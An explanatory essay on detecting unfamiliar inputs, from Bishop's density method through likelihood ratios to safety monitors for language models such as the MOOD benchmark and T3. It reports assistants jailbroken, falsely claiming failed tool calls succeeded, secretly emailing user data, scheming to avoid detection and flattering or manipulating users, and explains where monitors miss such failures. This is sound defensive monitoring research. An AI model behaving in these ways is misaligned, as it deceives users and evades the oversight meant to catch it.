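The simplest way to detect unfamiliar input is to check how probable it is under a model of the training data. Christopher Bishop proposed this in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Industry had been slow to adopt neural networks because engineers could not show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and inputs unlike the training data were one likely source of errors. Bishop's method estimates the probability density of the training data and flags any new input whose density falls below a threshold. He demonstrated it on a system for monitoring oil flow through pipelines.

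### Unfamiliar images with higher likelihood

By 2018, neural networks could estimate the density of whole images, so researchers could try Bishop's idea on much richer data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The trained model assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers from another collection, SVHN, than to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

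Likelihood is given here in bits per color value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits and images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 color values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore assigns a typical house-number image about 2³³⁰⁰ times the likelihood of a typical photograph.

The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. It also happened with two other kinds of image model, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image piece by piece much as a language model predicts tokens. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. But a model trained on house numbers did not, in turn, give photographs higher likelihoods. Images of a single solid color got the highest likelihoods of all, at 0.589 bits.

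### Why this happens

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that basic probability predicts this result. Suppose the familiar data follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a model has learned that curve perfectly. The unfamiliar data also has mean 0, but its standard deviation is only 0.1. The model's average log-density is

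−½ log(2π) − ½ × (average squared distance from 0)

This comes to −1.42 for the familiar data and −0.92 for the unfamiliar data, which scores higher because it stays close to the peak of the curve. With 3,072 independent measurements instead of one, the difference would grow to about 1,500.

Nalisnick and colleagues found roughly this pattern in images of house numbers, whose color values have about the same average as those of photographs but vary less. When they made images grayer, which reduces the variation, the likelihoods went up.

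Something similar can happen with text. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens, each of them "a" with probability 0.9 and "b" with probability 0.1. The most probable text is all "a", which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular text with ten "b"s. But there are so many texts with about ten "b"s that the model nearly always writes one of those, and it writes the all-"a" text only about once in 38,000 tries. A monitor that flags low likelihood would never flag the all-"a" text, even though it would be strange to see.

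One response is a typicality test, which flags inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. This would catch the all-"a" text but miss unfamiliar text with an ordinary likelihood. Researchers still disagree about how much typicality explains. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes two other proposed explanations, errors in the models' density estimates and simple visual features that familiar and unfamiliar images share.

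Two groups identified features of this kind. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) found that the likelihood a model trained on clothing pictures gave an image depended heavily on how much of the image was black background (a correlation of 0.85). Handwritten digits are mostly background, so the model gave them high likelihoods.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, pointed to complexity as a more general explanation. They averaged the colors in images of random noise over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single color, and the likelihood rose as the images became simpler. Across a dozen image collections, likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with the size of the compressed image file.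 File size alone would have detected unfamiliar images with about the same accuracy as the neural networks.

Length has a similar effect in text. Every additional token multiplies the likelihood by a number below one, so a short text usually has a higher likelihood than a long one, regardless of topic.

### Removing the background with a noise-trained model

If the background dominates the likelihood, one remedy is to build a second model that captures only the background and divide by its likelihood. Ren and colleagues did this in four steps:

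1. Train a model on the familiar data.
2. Make a damaged copy of that data by choosing positions at random, typically 10% to 20% of them, and replacing each symbol with a different one.
3. Train a second model of the same design on the damaged copy. An optional penalty on large weights keeps it from memorizing details.
4. Score a new input by its log-likelihood under the first model minus its log-likelihood under the second. A low score marks the input as unfamiliar.

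The damage breaks up the patterns that are specific to the familiar data but mostly preserves general statistics, such as the share of black pixels. Ren and colleagues treat an input as a background part x_B and a meaningful part x_S, and assume the two are independent. If p is the first model and p₀ the second, the score is

log [p(x_B) p(x_S)] − log [p₀(x_B) p₀(x_S)] ≈ log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S)

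The background terms cancel if both models predict the background equally well.

The method's DNA test is closer to language than its image tests are, because DNA is a sequence written in four letters that a model can predict one at a time. Ren and colleagues trained on fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested on 60 classes discovered after 2016. Raw likelihood depended heavily on the share of G and C in a fragment, which varies widely among bacteria and is a poor guide to whether a class is new. The table gives the AUROC for each score.

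| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| Known bacteria | Later discoveries | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The ratio nearly solved both image problems but only improved the DNA one. At 80% recall, its false positive rate on DNA was 47%, compared with 66% for raw likelihood. The method also needs some unfamiliar data to choose the amount of damage. For DNA, Ren and colleagues used bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, but they showed that simulated examples can also work.

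Ren and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish the original images from the damaged ones. In theory, a perfect classifier learns the same ratio that the two models give. But on clothing and digits its AUROC was only 0.455, slightly worse than guessing. They suggest that it learned features that detect damage but don't carry over to new kinds of images.

### Choosing a stand-in for unfamiliar data

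By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score for telling familiar from unfamiliar data is p_out(x) / p_in(x), where p_in is the distribution of familiar data and p_out the distribution of unfamiliar data. Nobody knows p_out, because unfamiliar data could be almost anything. Zhang and Wischik observe that many detection methods replace p_out with another distribution, which they call an OOD proxy, and differ mainly in the proxy they choose.

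| Proxy | What it assumes about unfamiliar data |
|---|---|
| A constant | Every possible input is equally likely |
| A model of damaged training data | It shares the background of familiar data but lacks its specific patterns |
| A file compressor | It has the simple regularities that a general-purpose compressor can use |
| A model of a large, general collection | It is ordinary material of any kind |

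Raw likelihood belongs in the first row. Dividing a constant by p_in(x) ranks inputs in the reverse order of p_in(x), so using raw likelihood implicitly assumes that unfamiliar data is uniformly distributed. Uniformly distributed text is random typing. A monitor for legal documents would in effect compare contracts with gibberish, and it could treat a recipe as familiar because a recipe is much more like a contract than like gibberish.

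Serrà and colleagues used the compressor in the third row. A program that compresses an image to L bits implies a probability of 2^(−L) for it, so their score is a log-likelihood ratio:

S(x) = −log₂ p_in(x) − L(x)

With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. The gain was smaller for CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other kinds of objects. Its AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow and from 0.526 to 0.535 with a version of PixelCNN. A compressor can correct for how simple an image is, but it can't measure whether the objects in it are familiar.

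Many researchers had presented ratios as fixes for a failure of likelihood. Zhang and Wischik instead treat the ratio as the principled method and raw likelihood as a special case that relies on a poor assumption. Their argument is persuasive, but it doesn't solve the hard part, which is finding a single proxy that works against many different kinds of unfamiliar data. They say that which proxies generalize is still an open question.

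### Comparing a pretrained model with its fine-tuned version

A pretrained language model is a natural proxy for unfamiliar text because it approximates human writing in general. Zhang, Wischik and colleagues divide the likelihood it assigns to a text by the likelihood a fine-tuned version assigns. They tested this by fine-tuning 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on various collections of text. The first two rows below use posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, as the familiar text. In the other rows, both the familiar and unfamiliar texts are requests to automated assistants, on different subjects.

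| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Movie-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Full movie reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| ROSTD | Other requests | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| SNIPS | Other requests | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150 | Other requests | 0.821 | 0.917 |

The AUROC of 0.008 means almost every movie-review sentence had a higher likelihood than almost every newsgroup post. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the posts being much longer.

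The ratio's perfect score on the same pair could partly reflect length, because the log-ratio is summed over tokens. If fine-tuning made every token slightly more probable, the sentences would look more unfamiliar than the posts just because they are shorter. The result for full movie reviews is better evidence. Those reviews tended to have lower likelihoods than the posts, so the ratio is unlikely to have detected them just because they were short.

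Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, measured how much text length can inflate a detector's results. One detector of unfamiliar text had its AUROC on spam fall from 0.919 to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length. Its AUROC on attempts to bypass a model's safety training fell from 0.836 to 0.455. Other detectors lost less, and some improved. These detectors used a model's internal activations rather than a likelihood ratio, but the same check would be worth running on ratios.

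The assistant requests are a harder test because familiar and unfamiliar requests look similar. The ratio beat raw likelihood on all three collections. A competing method that also used labels for the kinds of familiar requests reached 0.998 on ROSTD, 0.978 on SNIPS and 0.982 on CLINC150. The labels made little difference on ROSTD and SNIPS but a large one on CLINC150, which has 150 kinds of familiar request. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this variety made the labels so useful.

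The larger, 13-billion-parameter Llama didn't close the gap, scoring 0.915 on CLINC150. But scale may have mattered at smaller sizes. In 2022, Jin and colleagues found that the same ratio did worse than their own method when computed with the much smaller GPT-2. With Llama, the ratio now beats that method.

Using a pretrained model as the proxy means assuming that unfamiliar text is still fluent language. Raw likelihood beat the ratio on two spam collections where that assumption failed because the text was full of deliberate misspellings or email headers.

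### Scoring a question by its answer

Questions are often too short to reveal much about their subject. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the fine-tuned model answer each question and scored the answer as well. They expected a specialized model to give strange answers outside its field. For example, they asked MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on math problems, whether there are nuclear power plants in the United States. It calculated that 30 of the 50 states have one, worked out that this was 60%, multiplied 60% by 50, and answered 30.

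The researchers compared versions of the ratio computed on the question, on the answer alone, and on the answer given the question. The table shows results for MetaMath, with math problems as the familiar material, and for a model fine-tuned on legal text, with legal questions as the familiar material.

| Model | Unfamiliar questions | Question | Answer alone | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
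| Math | Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.739 |
| Math | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.751 |
| Math | Everyday physical tasks (PIQA) | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.988 |
| Legal | Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.392 |
| Legal | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.131 |
| Legal | Everyday physical tasks (PIQA) | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.005 |

The score for the answer given the question was the best of the three for the math model, but for the legal model it ranked almost every everyday question as more familiar than almost every legal one. The limit on one-reference scores helps explain how this can happen. The fine-tuned model wrote the answer and is in the denominator, so if the software samples from that model's unaltered probabilities, the limit applies and the ratio can't be consistently high on unfamiliar questions.

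The score therefore works only if it falls further below 1 on familiar questions than on unfamiliar ones. On average, the log-ratio is minus the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model's answers from the pretrained model's, so the score works if fine-tuning changed the answers most within the model's own field. If fine-tuning also changed the model's general style, and the answers to everyday questions are longer, everyday questions can score lower than questions in the model's field. This could plausibly explain the legal model's results, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

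Scoring the answer alone avoids the limit, because the denominator no longer uses the context in which the model wrote the answer. Zhang and colleagues recommend this score as the most consistent, but it isn't reliably good. Its AUROC was 0.496, about chance, when it was used with a 13-billion-parameter MetaMath model to separate familiar grade-school math problems from unfamiliar SQuAD questions. An operator would need to test these scores on examples from the intended use before relying on any of them.

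### Why a perfect model wouldn't rescue raw likelihood

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that raw likelihood would be unreliable even if the model were exactly right, because a density depends on how the data is represented.

In an invented example, a familiar source draws squares with sides between 0 and 1, all equally likely, so its density is 1 at every side length. If the same squares are described by their areas, the density is higher for small squares, because sides from 0 to 0.1 all fall into the narrower range of areas from 0 to 0.01. Converting a density from sides to areas means dividing it by twice the side. A second source favors large squares, and its density at each side length is twice that length.

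| | Square with side 0.1 | Square with side 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar source, density by side | 1 | 1 |
| Familiar source, density by area | 5 | 0.56 |
| Second source, density by side | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Second source, density by area | 1 | 1 |
| Second source ÷ familiar source, either way | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Measured by side, neither square is unusual for the familiar source. Measured by area, the large one looks nine times as unusual as the small one, though nothing about the squares has changed. The ratio of the two sources stays the same because the conversion divides both densities by the same number. The same holds for any reversible way of re-encoding data. If f is the encoding and J(x) is the factor by which it stretches the space around x, then

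[q(x) / J(x)] / [p(x) / J(x)] = q(x) / p(x)

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for continuous data and under mild conditions, a reversible encoding can give each point any chosen density. Someone could therefore re-encode the data to make a density-based detector rank inputs in any order, without changing the model. Typicality tests have the same weakness. Even an encoding that must preserve the overall distribution can swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one.

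The proof doesn't apply directly to text, because tokens are discrete and a reversible re-encoding leaves their probabilities unchanged. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that a similar problem arises when deciding which texts count as the same. Suppose a model answers a question "no" 10% of the time, always in the same word, and "yes" 90% of the time, spread evenly over 10,000 wordings. Each wording of "yes" has a probability of only 0.00009, so a likelihood filter would flag all of them before the "no", even though "yes" is the more common answer.

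A ratio can correct for this. If a second model answers "yes" half of the time, using the same wordings in the same proportions, its probability for each wording of "yes" is 0.00005. The ratio of the second model's probability to the first's is then 0.56 for every wording of "yes" and 5 for "no", the same as if each answer had only one wording. In practice, two models rarely spread their probability over wordings in the same way, so the correction is only partial.

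Using a ratio requires what Le Lan and Dinh call "an explicit guess on how the anomalies should be distributed". They cite a proof that no test can beat chance if the outlier distribution is left completely unspecified, so any detector has to make such a guess, explicitly or implicitly.

### Objections and tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments suggest that modeling familiar data better doesn't always make a model better at detecting unfamiliar data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes an experiment that gradually worsened a good model's fit to familiar data, and detection improved at every step. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found that image models stopped partway through training mostly detected unfamiliar images better than fully trained ones. Both results concern a single model's likelihood, but they suggest that an operator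 shouldn't choose reference models for a ratio just because they predict text well.

Other researchers still use likelihood but apply it to different data. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, blame likelihood's failures on the properties of pixels. They ran images through a pretrained network and estimated the likelihood of the representations, the lists of numbers it computed from each image. Likelihood then performed about as well as the best existing methods. This fits Le Lan and Dinh's argument that the encoding matters, though it doesn't show how to predict which encoding will work.

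The strongest rival to a ratio may be a detector that uses the deployed model's own representations. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compared two such detectors on 59 combinations of models and tasks in images and text. One measures how far an input is from the average familiar example, adjusting for the usual spread. The other uses a small trained network to estimate whether the input is typical of its neighborhood. Both improved with stronger models, and the difference between them became negligible. With Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, the second detector added only 5.4 milliseconds per input. Neither detector needs labels, a fine-tuned copy of the model or a second language model.

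But distance scores can also rank inputs backwards. Saghir trained a simple classifier on nine features of a language model's activations, and it distinguished hateful tweets from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.644. With the same features, distance from the ordinary tweets had an AUROC of only 0.444, so the hateful tweets tended to look more normal than the ordinary ones. The hateful tweets were centered farther from the reference point but were more tightly clustered, so many of them were still closer to it than ordinary tweets were. Image models misranked house numbers in 2018 for a similar reason.

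*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes likelihood ratios, typicality tests and similar methods because they all reduce a model's output to one or a few numbers. Its alternative keeps the likelihoods computed at many points inside the model, but it evaluates inputs in batches, and a monitor often has to evaluate one text at a time.

Detecting unfamiliar text remains much easier in some settings than in others. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) improved on earlier methods by learning how to combine a language model's representations of individual tokens instead of averaging them. At 95% recall, this cut the false positive rate from 28% to 5% on a news summarization task, but only from 77% to 70% on English-to-French translation.

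## Unfamiliar behavior is not the same as unsafe behavior

A detector of unfamiliar text measures how closely a conversation resembles the detector's training data, but the operator usually wants to know whether the conversation is safe. The examples below assume that all function calls (an assistant's requests to outside software) in the training data succeed.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | An assistant creates a playlist and truthfully says so | A user asks where people are less intelligent, and the assistant lists countries |
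| Unfamiliar | An assistant tells a knock-knock joke in Swahili | The music software returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready |

A guard model should flag the unsafe conversations in the right-hand column, but it may miss the false claim about the playlist because function calls appeared only in safe conversations in its training data. A detector of unfamiliar text should flag the bottom row, including the harmless joke. A monitor that combines the two could catch both unsafe conversations, but with some false alarms.

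### The MOOD benchmark

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this combination in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, using a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). It is hard to find failures that an existing guard model wasn't trained on, because developers use huge safety datasets and soon add any new failure that researchers publish. So Feng and colleagues trained their own guard models on data that left out certain known failures.

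The guard models' training set has 85,164 conversations, with prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with AI assistants. A language model wrote answers with varying degrees of harmful intent, and a second model judged how harmful each answer was, which determined its label. The underlying language models' pretraining data may still have described the missing failures, but Feng and colleagues argue that models learn which behavior is acceptable mostly from later training.

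MOOD tests monitors on seven kinds of failure that the training set excludes. The first four involve unfamiliar prompts, and the last three involve ordinary prompts with unfamiliar answers.

- Jailbreaks, in which a disguised request gets the assistant to help with something harmful.
- False claims about missing tools, in which the assistant pretends that a tool exists or that a failed call succeeded.
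- Hidden tool use, such as emailing a user's data to someone without telling the user.
- Insecure code.
- Scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful plan and an effort to avoid detection.
- Extreme sycophancy, or excessive flattery.
- Controlling answers, which subtly push users toward actions that will hurt them.

Feng and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, or about 22 of the 2,160 in the test set. They then measured recall on each kind of failure.

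### Combining a guard model with detectors of unfamiliar text

For one of their detectors, they fine-tuned a language model on the safe training conversations, including the users' messages, and scored each new conversation by its average perplexity per token.

Another uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the center of a cloud of points, relative to how widely the cloud spreads in that direction. Each point here is a list of activations from the guard model's last layer at the end of a conversation, and the cloud comes from safe training conversations. If a is the list for a new conversation, μ is the average list, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together, the distance is

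D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

Suppose there are only two activations, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. A conversation that is two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1. A conversation that is two above on the first and two below on the second has a distance of 8.9, because that combination is rare.

The combined monitor adds the two kinds of score:

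combined score = guard score + λ × unfamiliarity score

Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. They did not use the seven unseen failures to choose it, since those would then no longer have been unseen. To combine the detectors, they put the two unfamiliarity scores on a common scale and averaged them.

The table shows recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google.

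| Test set | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
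| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling answers | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7% with both detectors. That average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, which the guard model already caught. On the seven unseen failures alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. The gains came from jailbreaks, scheming, sycophancy and controlling answers, while recall stayed near zero on insecure code and false claims about missing tools.

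The size of the gain depends on the setting. With a stricter threshold, which flagged only 0.5% of familiar safe conversations, the best combination reached 36.0%, compared with 33.7% for the guard model alone. With the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, adding both detectors raised average recall only from 40.4% to 40.8%, though Feng and colleagues suspect they trained this model with unsuitable settings. In the most favorable comparison, between models from the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors reached 36.7%, slightly more than a 32-billion-parameter guard model without them.

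An alternative is to train the guard model on more kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues added six of the seven failures to the training data and tested on the seventh, repeating this for each failure. With Gemma 2 9B, recall reached 81.6% on scheming and 40.7% on hidden tool use, but only 1.9% on insecure code. Average recall over the seven was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the detectors. Some of this improvement comes from similarities between the failures, especially the two kinds of tool deception. The improvement also varied between models, and the largest Qwen guard model caught only 0.5% of hidden tool use after the same training. Still, the results suggest that an operator who has labeled examples of related failures should use them before relying on a detector of unfamiliar text.

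### How averaging hides a few strange tokens

Perplexity helped detect sycophancy but not tool deception, and Feng and colleagues looked at individual tokens to find out why. In one sycophantic conversation, a user claims to have murdered 13 people and asks if the assistant is proud. The assistant responds with lavish praise, and many of the tokens in it have high perplexity. In another conversation, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a function that calculates mortgage payments. Only a few tokens there have high perplexity, so they barely raise the average over the whole conversation.

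Suppose a conversation has 400 ordinary tokens, each with a negative log-probability of 1. Its perplexity is then e¹, or about 2.7.

| Conversation | Average negative log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens ordinary | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 10 tokens at 6, the rest ordinary | 1.125 | 3.1 |
| 100 tokens at 3, the rest ordinary | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A monitor with a threshold of 3.5 would flag the last conversation and miss the second, even though the second contains much stranger tokens.

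Adding perplexity reduced recall on both kinds of tool deception. This may be because function calls are repetitive and easy to predict, so they lower a conversation's average perplexity and its combined score. Deception is also hard to detect from probabilities partly because a false report of success may be ordinary text, since assistants often truthfully write that a playlist is ready.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, addressed a similar problem in probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Averaging over a long prompt diluted the signal from a short harmful passage. One of their designs uses the highest-scoring token instead, and another averages the scores in every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. In the invented example, if the ten strange tokens were consecutive, the highest window would score 6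 rather than 1.125.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a probe that raises an alarm only when several windows score high, so that a single odd token doesn't cause a false alarm. This makes sense for a long harmful discussion, but the probe could miss a failure confined to one short function call.

### What distance can miss

Mahalanobis distance avoids this averaging in MOOD because it uses only the activations at the last token, but it still did poorly on code and tools. When Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of their largest Qwen guard model, familiar conversations fell mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling answers also fell along this line, so they looked partly familiar, and adding Mahalanobis distance helped less. Tool deception and insecure code were farther from the line, and their detection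 improved more in relative terms, but it had started at almost zero.

A network may also discard information that a distance score depends on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives the example of an image classifier trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. Mahalanobis distance detected pictures of dogs with an AUROC of just 0.537, because the classifier had not learned features that distinguish dogs from cats. A guard model trained to separate safe from unsafe conversations may have learned little about whether a function call failed.

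Even when the useful features exist, the detector can't identify them. In the same work, restricting the distance to the most informative directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and directions chosen for one collection made detection worse on others.

### False alarms on harmless conversations

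Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to measure false alarms on harmless unfamiliar text. They kept the thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Monitor | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% |
| With both | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

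Suppose 2% of a service's 10,000 daily conversations are in a language that the monitor hasn't seen. At a false alarm rate of 98.4%, those 200 conversations would produce 197 false alarms, about twice as many as the other 9,800 conversations.

Feng and colleagues reply that developers can check such conversations and add them to the detector's training data. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations cut the false positive rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, still far above the intended 1%, while average recall on the unsafe test sets stayed at 44.8%. This fix needs few examples, but someone has to notice the problem first. Each new language, file format or product feature could require another round of checking.

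MOOD also has no unsafe Swahili conversations, so the test doesn't show whether the detector would catch them. Adding safe Swahili examples could make the detector treat all Swahili text as familiar. The guard model's 0% false positive rate is also hard to interpret without unsafe examples, because a monitor that never flagged Swahili text would get the same result.

### Treating unsafe text as atypical

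In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) try to detect harmful text without using any harmful examples. Their method, T3, learns what safe prompts look like and flags prompts that differ from them.

T3 uses three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Around each safe reference text, it draws a ball that reaches that text's nearest safe neighbors. It checks whether the new text falls inside any of these balls, and counts how many. It also draws a ball around the new text that reaches its nearest neighbors among the other texts under test, and checks whether any safe texts fall inside that ball, and what share of them do. The three embedding models each give these four measurements, for 12 numbers in total. A final model, fitted only to the numbers from safe texts, turns the 12 numbers into a score.

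In the main tests, the safe texts were prompts written for AI assistants, and about 40,000 of them were used for training. The table gives the AUROC for one of T3's two versions and for the best competing method on each set.

| Harmful text | T3 | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets (OffensEval) | 0.994 | 0.921 |
| Hateful or offensive tweets (Davidson) | 0.991 | 0.979 |
| Toxic comments (Civil Comments) | 0.968 | 0.971 |
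| Harmful requests (AdvBench) | 0.958 | 0.891 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 0.810 | 0.889 |
| Harmful prompts (BeaverTails) | 0.608 | 0.853 |
| Harmful prompts (XSTest) | 0.580 | 0.842 |

T3 did best on tweets, but its safe examples were not tweets, so a detector could score well by distinguishing tweets from requests to an assistant, without detecting anything offensive. Saghir's distance score did no better than chance when both sets were tweets. T3's weak results on BeaverTails and XSTest fit this explanation, because many harmful prompts in those sets are plainly worded questions that look like normal requests. The other version of T3 did better on both, at 0.728 and 0.679, but still scored below the best guard model.

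T3's multilingual results have the same weakness. Its AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.982 in all 14 languages of one benchmark, but the test prompts in each language were all harmful. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how many harmless prompts in those languages T3 would flag, which is a concern given MOOD's results on Swahili. Ganguly and colleagues did test T3 on safe prompts that sound dangerous, and it had an AUROC of 0.934, but they had first trained that detector on 3,500 prompts of the same kind.

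Ganguly and colleagues also report very low false positive rates at 95% recall, including 2.0% on OffensEval and 3.5% on Davidson, compared with 51.7% and 10.7% for the best competitor. However, these figures are probably the share of harmful texts that T3 missed when it flagged 5% of safe ones. In a test with 46 jailbreaks disguised as students' questions and 250 safe prompts, the reported rate was 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 but does not match any whole number out of 250. Missing so few harmful texts would still be a good result, but the 5% threshold would be looser than MOOD's 1%.

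The low error rates also depend on testing many texts together. Without the two measurements that use the other texts being tested, T3's error rate rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. A monitor that must judge a single prompt on its own might therefore do much worse than in the main results.

T3 also needs safe examples that differ from the harmful ones. When Ganguly and colleagues used the preferred answers in HH-RLHF as safe text and the rejected answers as harmful text, no method did much better than chance. Many of the preferred answers contained profanity, and the two answers in a pair often differed by only a few words.

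### What a likelihood ratio might change

None of MOOD's main methods uses a likelihood ratio. The perplexity detector uses a single model, so it has the weaknesses of raw likelihood. The appendix doesn't include a ratio for comparison. Ganguly and colleagues did not test one either. They object that running two language models takes too much compute and that a pretrained model may not cover every kind of anomaly.

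MOOD already has the pretrained and fine-tuned models needed for the ratio that Zhang and colleagues used. This ratio should reduce perplexity's false alarms on Swahili. If a Swahili conversation has a perplexity of 20 under the pretrained model and 22 under the fine-tuned one, most of the surprise cancels, leaving a ratio of 1.1 per token. But it might not cancel if fine-tuning on English conversations made the model much worse at Swahili.

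The ratio might also flag more insecure code, because the pretrained model was trained on plenty of code and the fine-tuning conversations contain little. It would probably flag secure code too, and MOOD has no set of harmless code for measuring those false alarms. For tool deception, the ratio could help only if the two models assigned different probabilities to the few tokens that reveal the deception, and averaging over tokens would still dilute that difference.

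Even then, the ratio would measure familiarity and not safety, unless the two models differed in how likely they are to produce unsafe text.

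## Detecting harmful text with a deliberately bad reference model

An obvious way to get two models that differ in this respect is to make a badly behaved copy of an ordinary model. The copy is the skewed reference and goes in the numerator of the ratio, with the ordinary model in the denominator.

### Making a skewed reference

The most direct way to make a bad reference model is to fine-tune a model on examples of the unwanted behavior. Researchers already make such models, called model organisms, to study how faults arise and whether they can be detected. They have trained some on bad medical advice and others on risky financial advice. Training on such narrow material can also make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. A monitor that uses one of these models as its reference might therefore detect more than the fault the model was trained on.

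Developers can also make the reference model by fine-tuning a chat model to stop refusing harmful requests. They can do this with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. A monitor can then keep one copy of the chat model in memory and get both likelihoods by switching the extra parameters on and off.

Prompting requires no training, because the same model can score the text under a bad instruction and a good one.

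However the reference model is made, an operator should check that it has the intended skew. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tests this with pairs of replies to the same prompt, one misaligned and one aligned. The model's preference for the misaligned reply is that reply's average log-probability per token minus the aligned reply's, and the test is whether fine-tuning increases this preference. The paper notes that the preference doesn't directly estimate how often the model would write misaligned replies, so it measures that separately. But a monitor uses only the probabilities, so a model that seldom writes bad replies could still be a useful reference.

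The preference for the bad reply can also rise mainly because the good reply has become less probable. Suppose fine-tuning changes the bad reply's average log-probability from −2.0 to −1.9 and the good reply's from −1.0 to −1.8. The preference rises by 0.9, but 0.8 of that comes from the drop in the good reply's log-probability. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the good reply's probability can change for reasons unconnected to misalignment, and it reports the bad reply's probability separately where it can.

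### What should cancel, and what doesn't

Ideally, the two models would differ only in the unwanted behavior. The skewed reference would then assign every text the ordinary model's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on that behavior alone:

p_skewed(x) = p_ordinary(x) × h(x) / Z

Here h(x) is large for text that shows the behavior and small for text that doesn't, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing by p_ordinary(x) leaves h(x) / Z. The effects of subject, grammar and length on the probability cancel, so the score ranks texts by the behavior alone.

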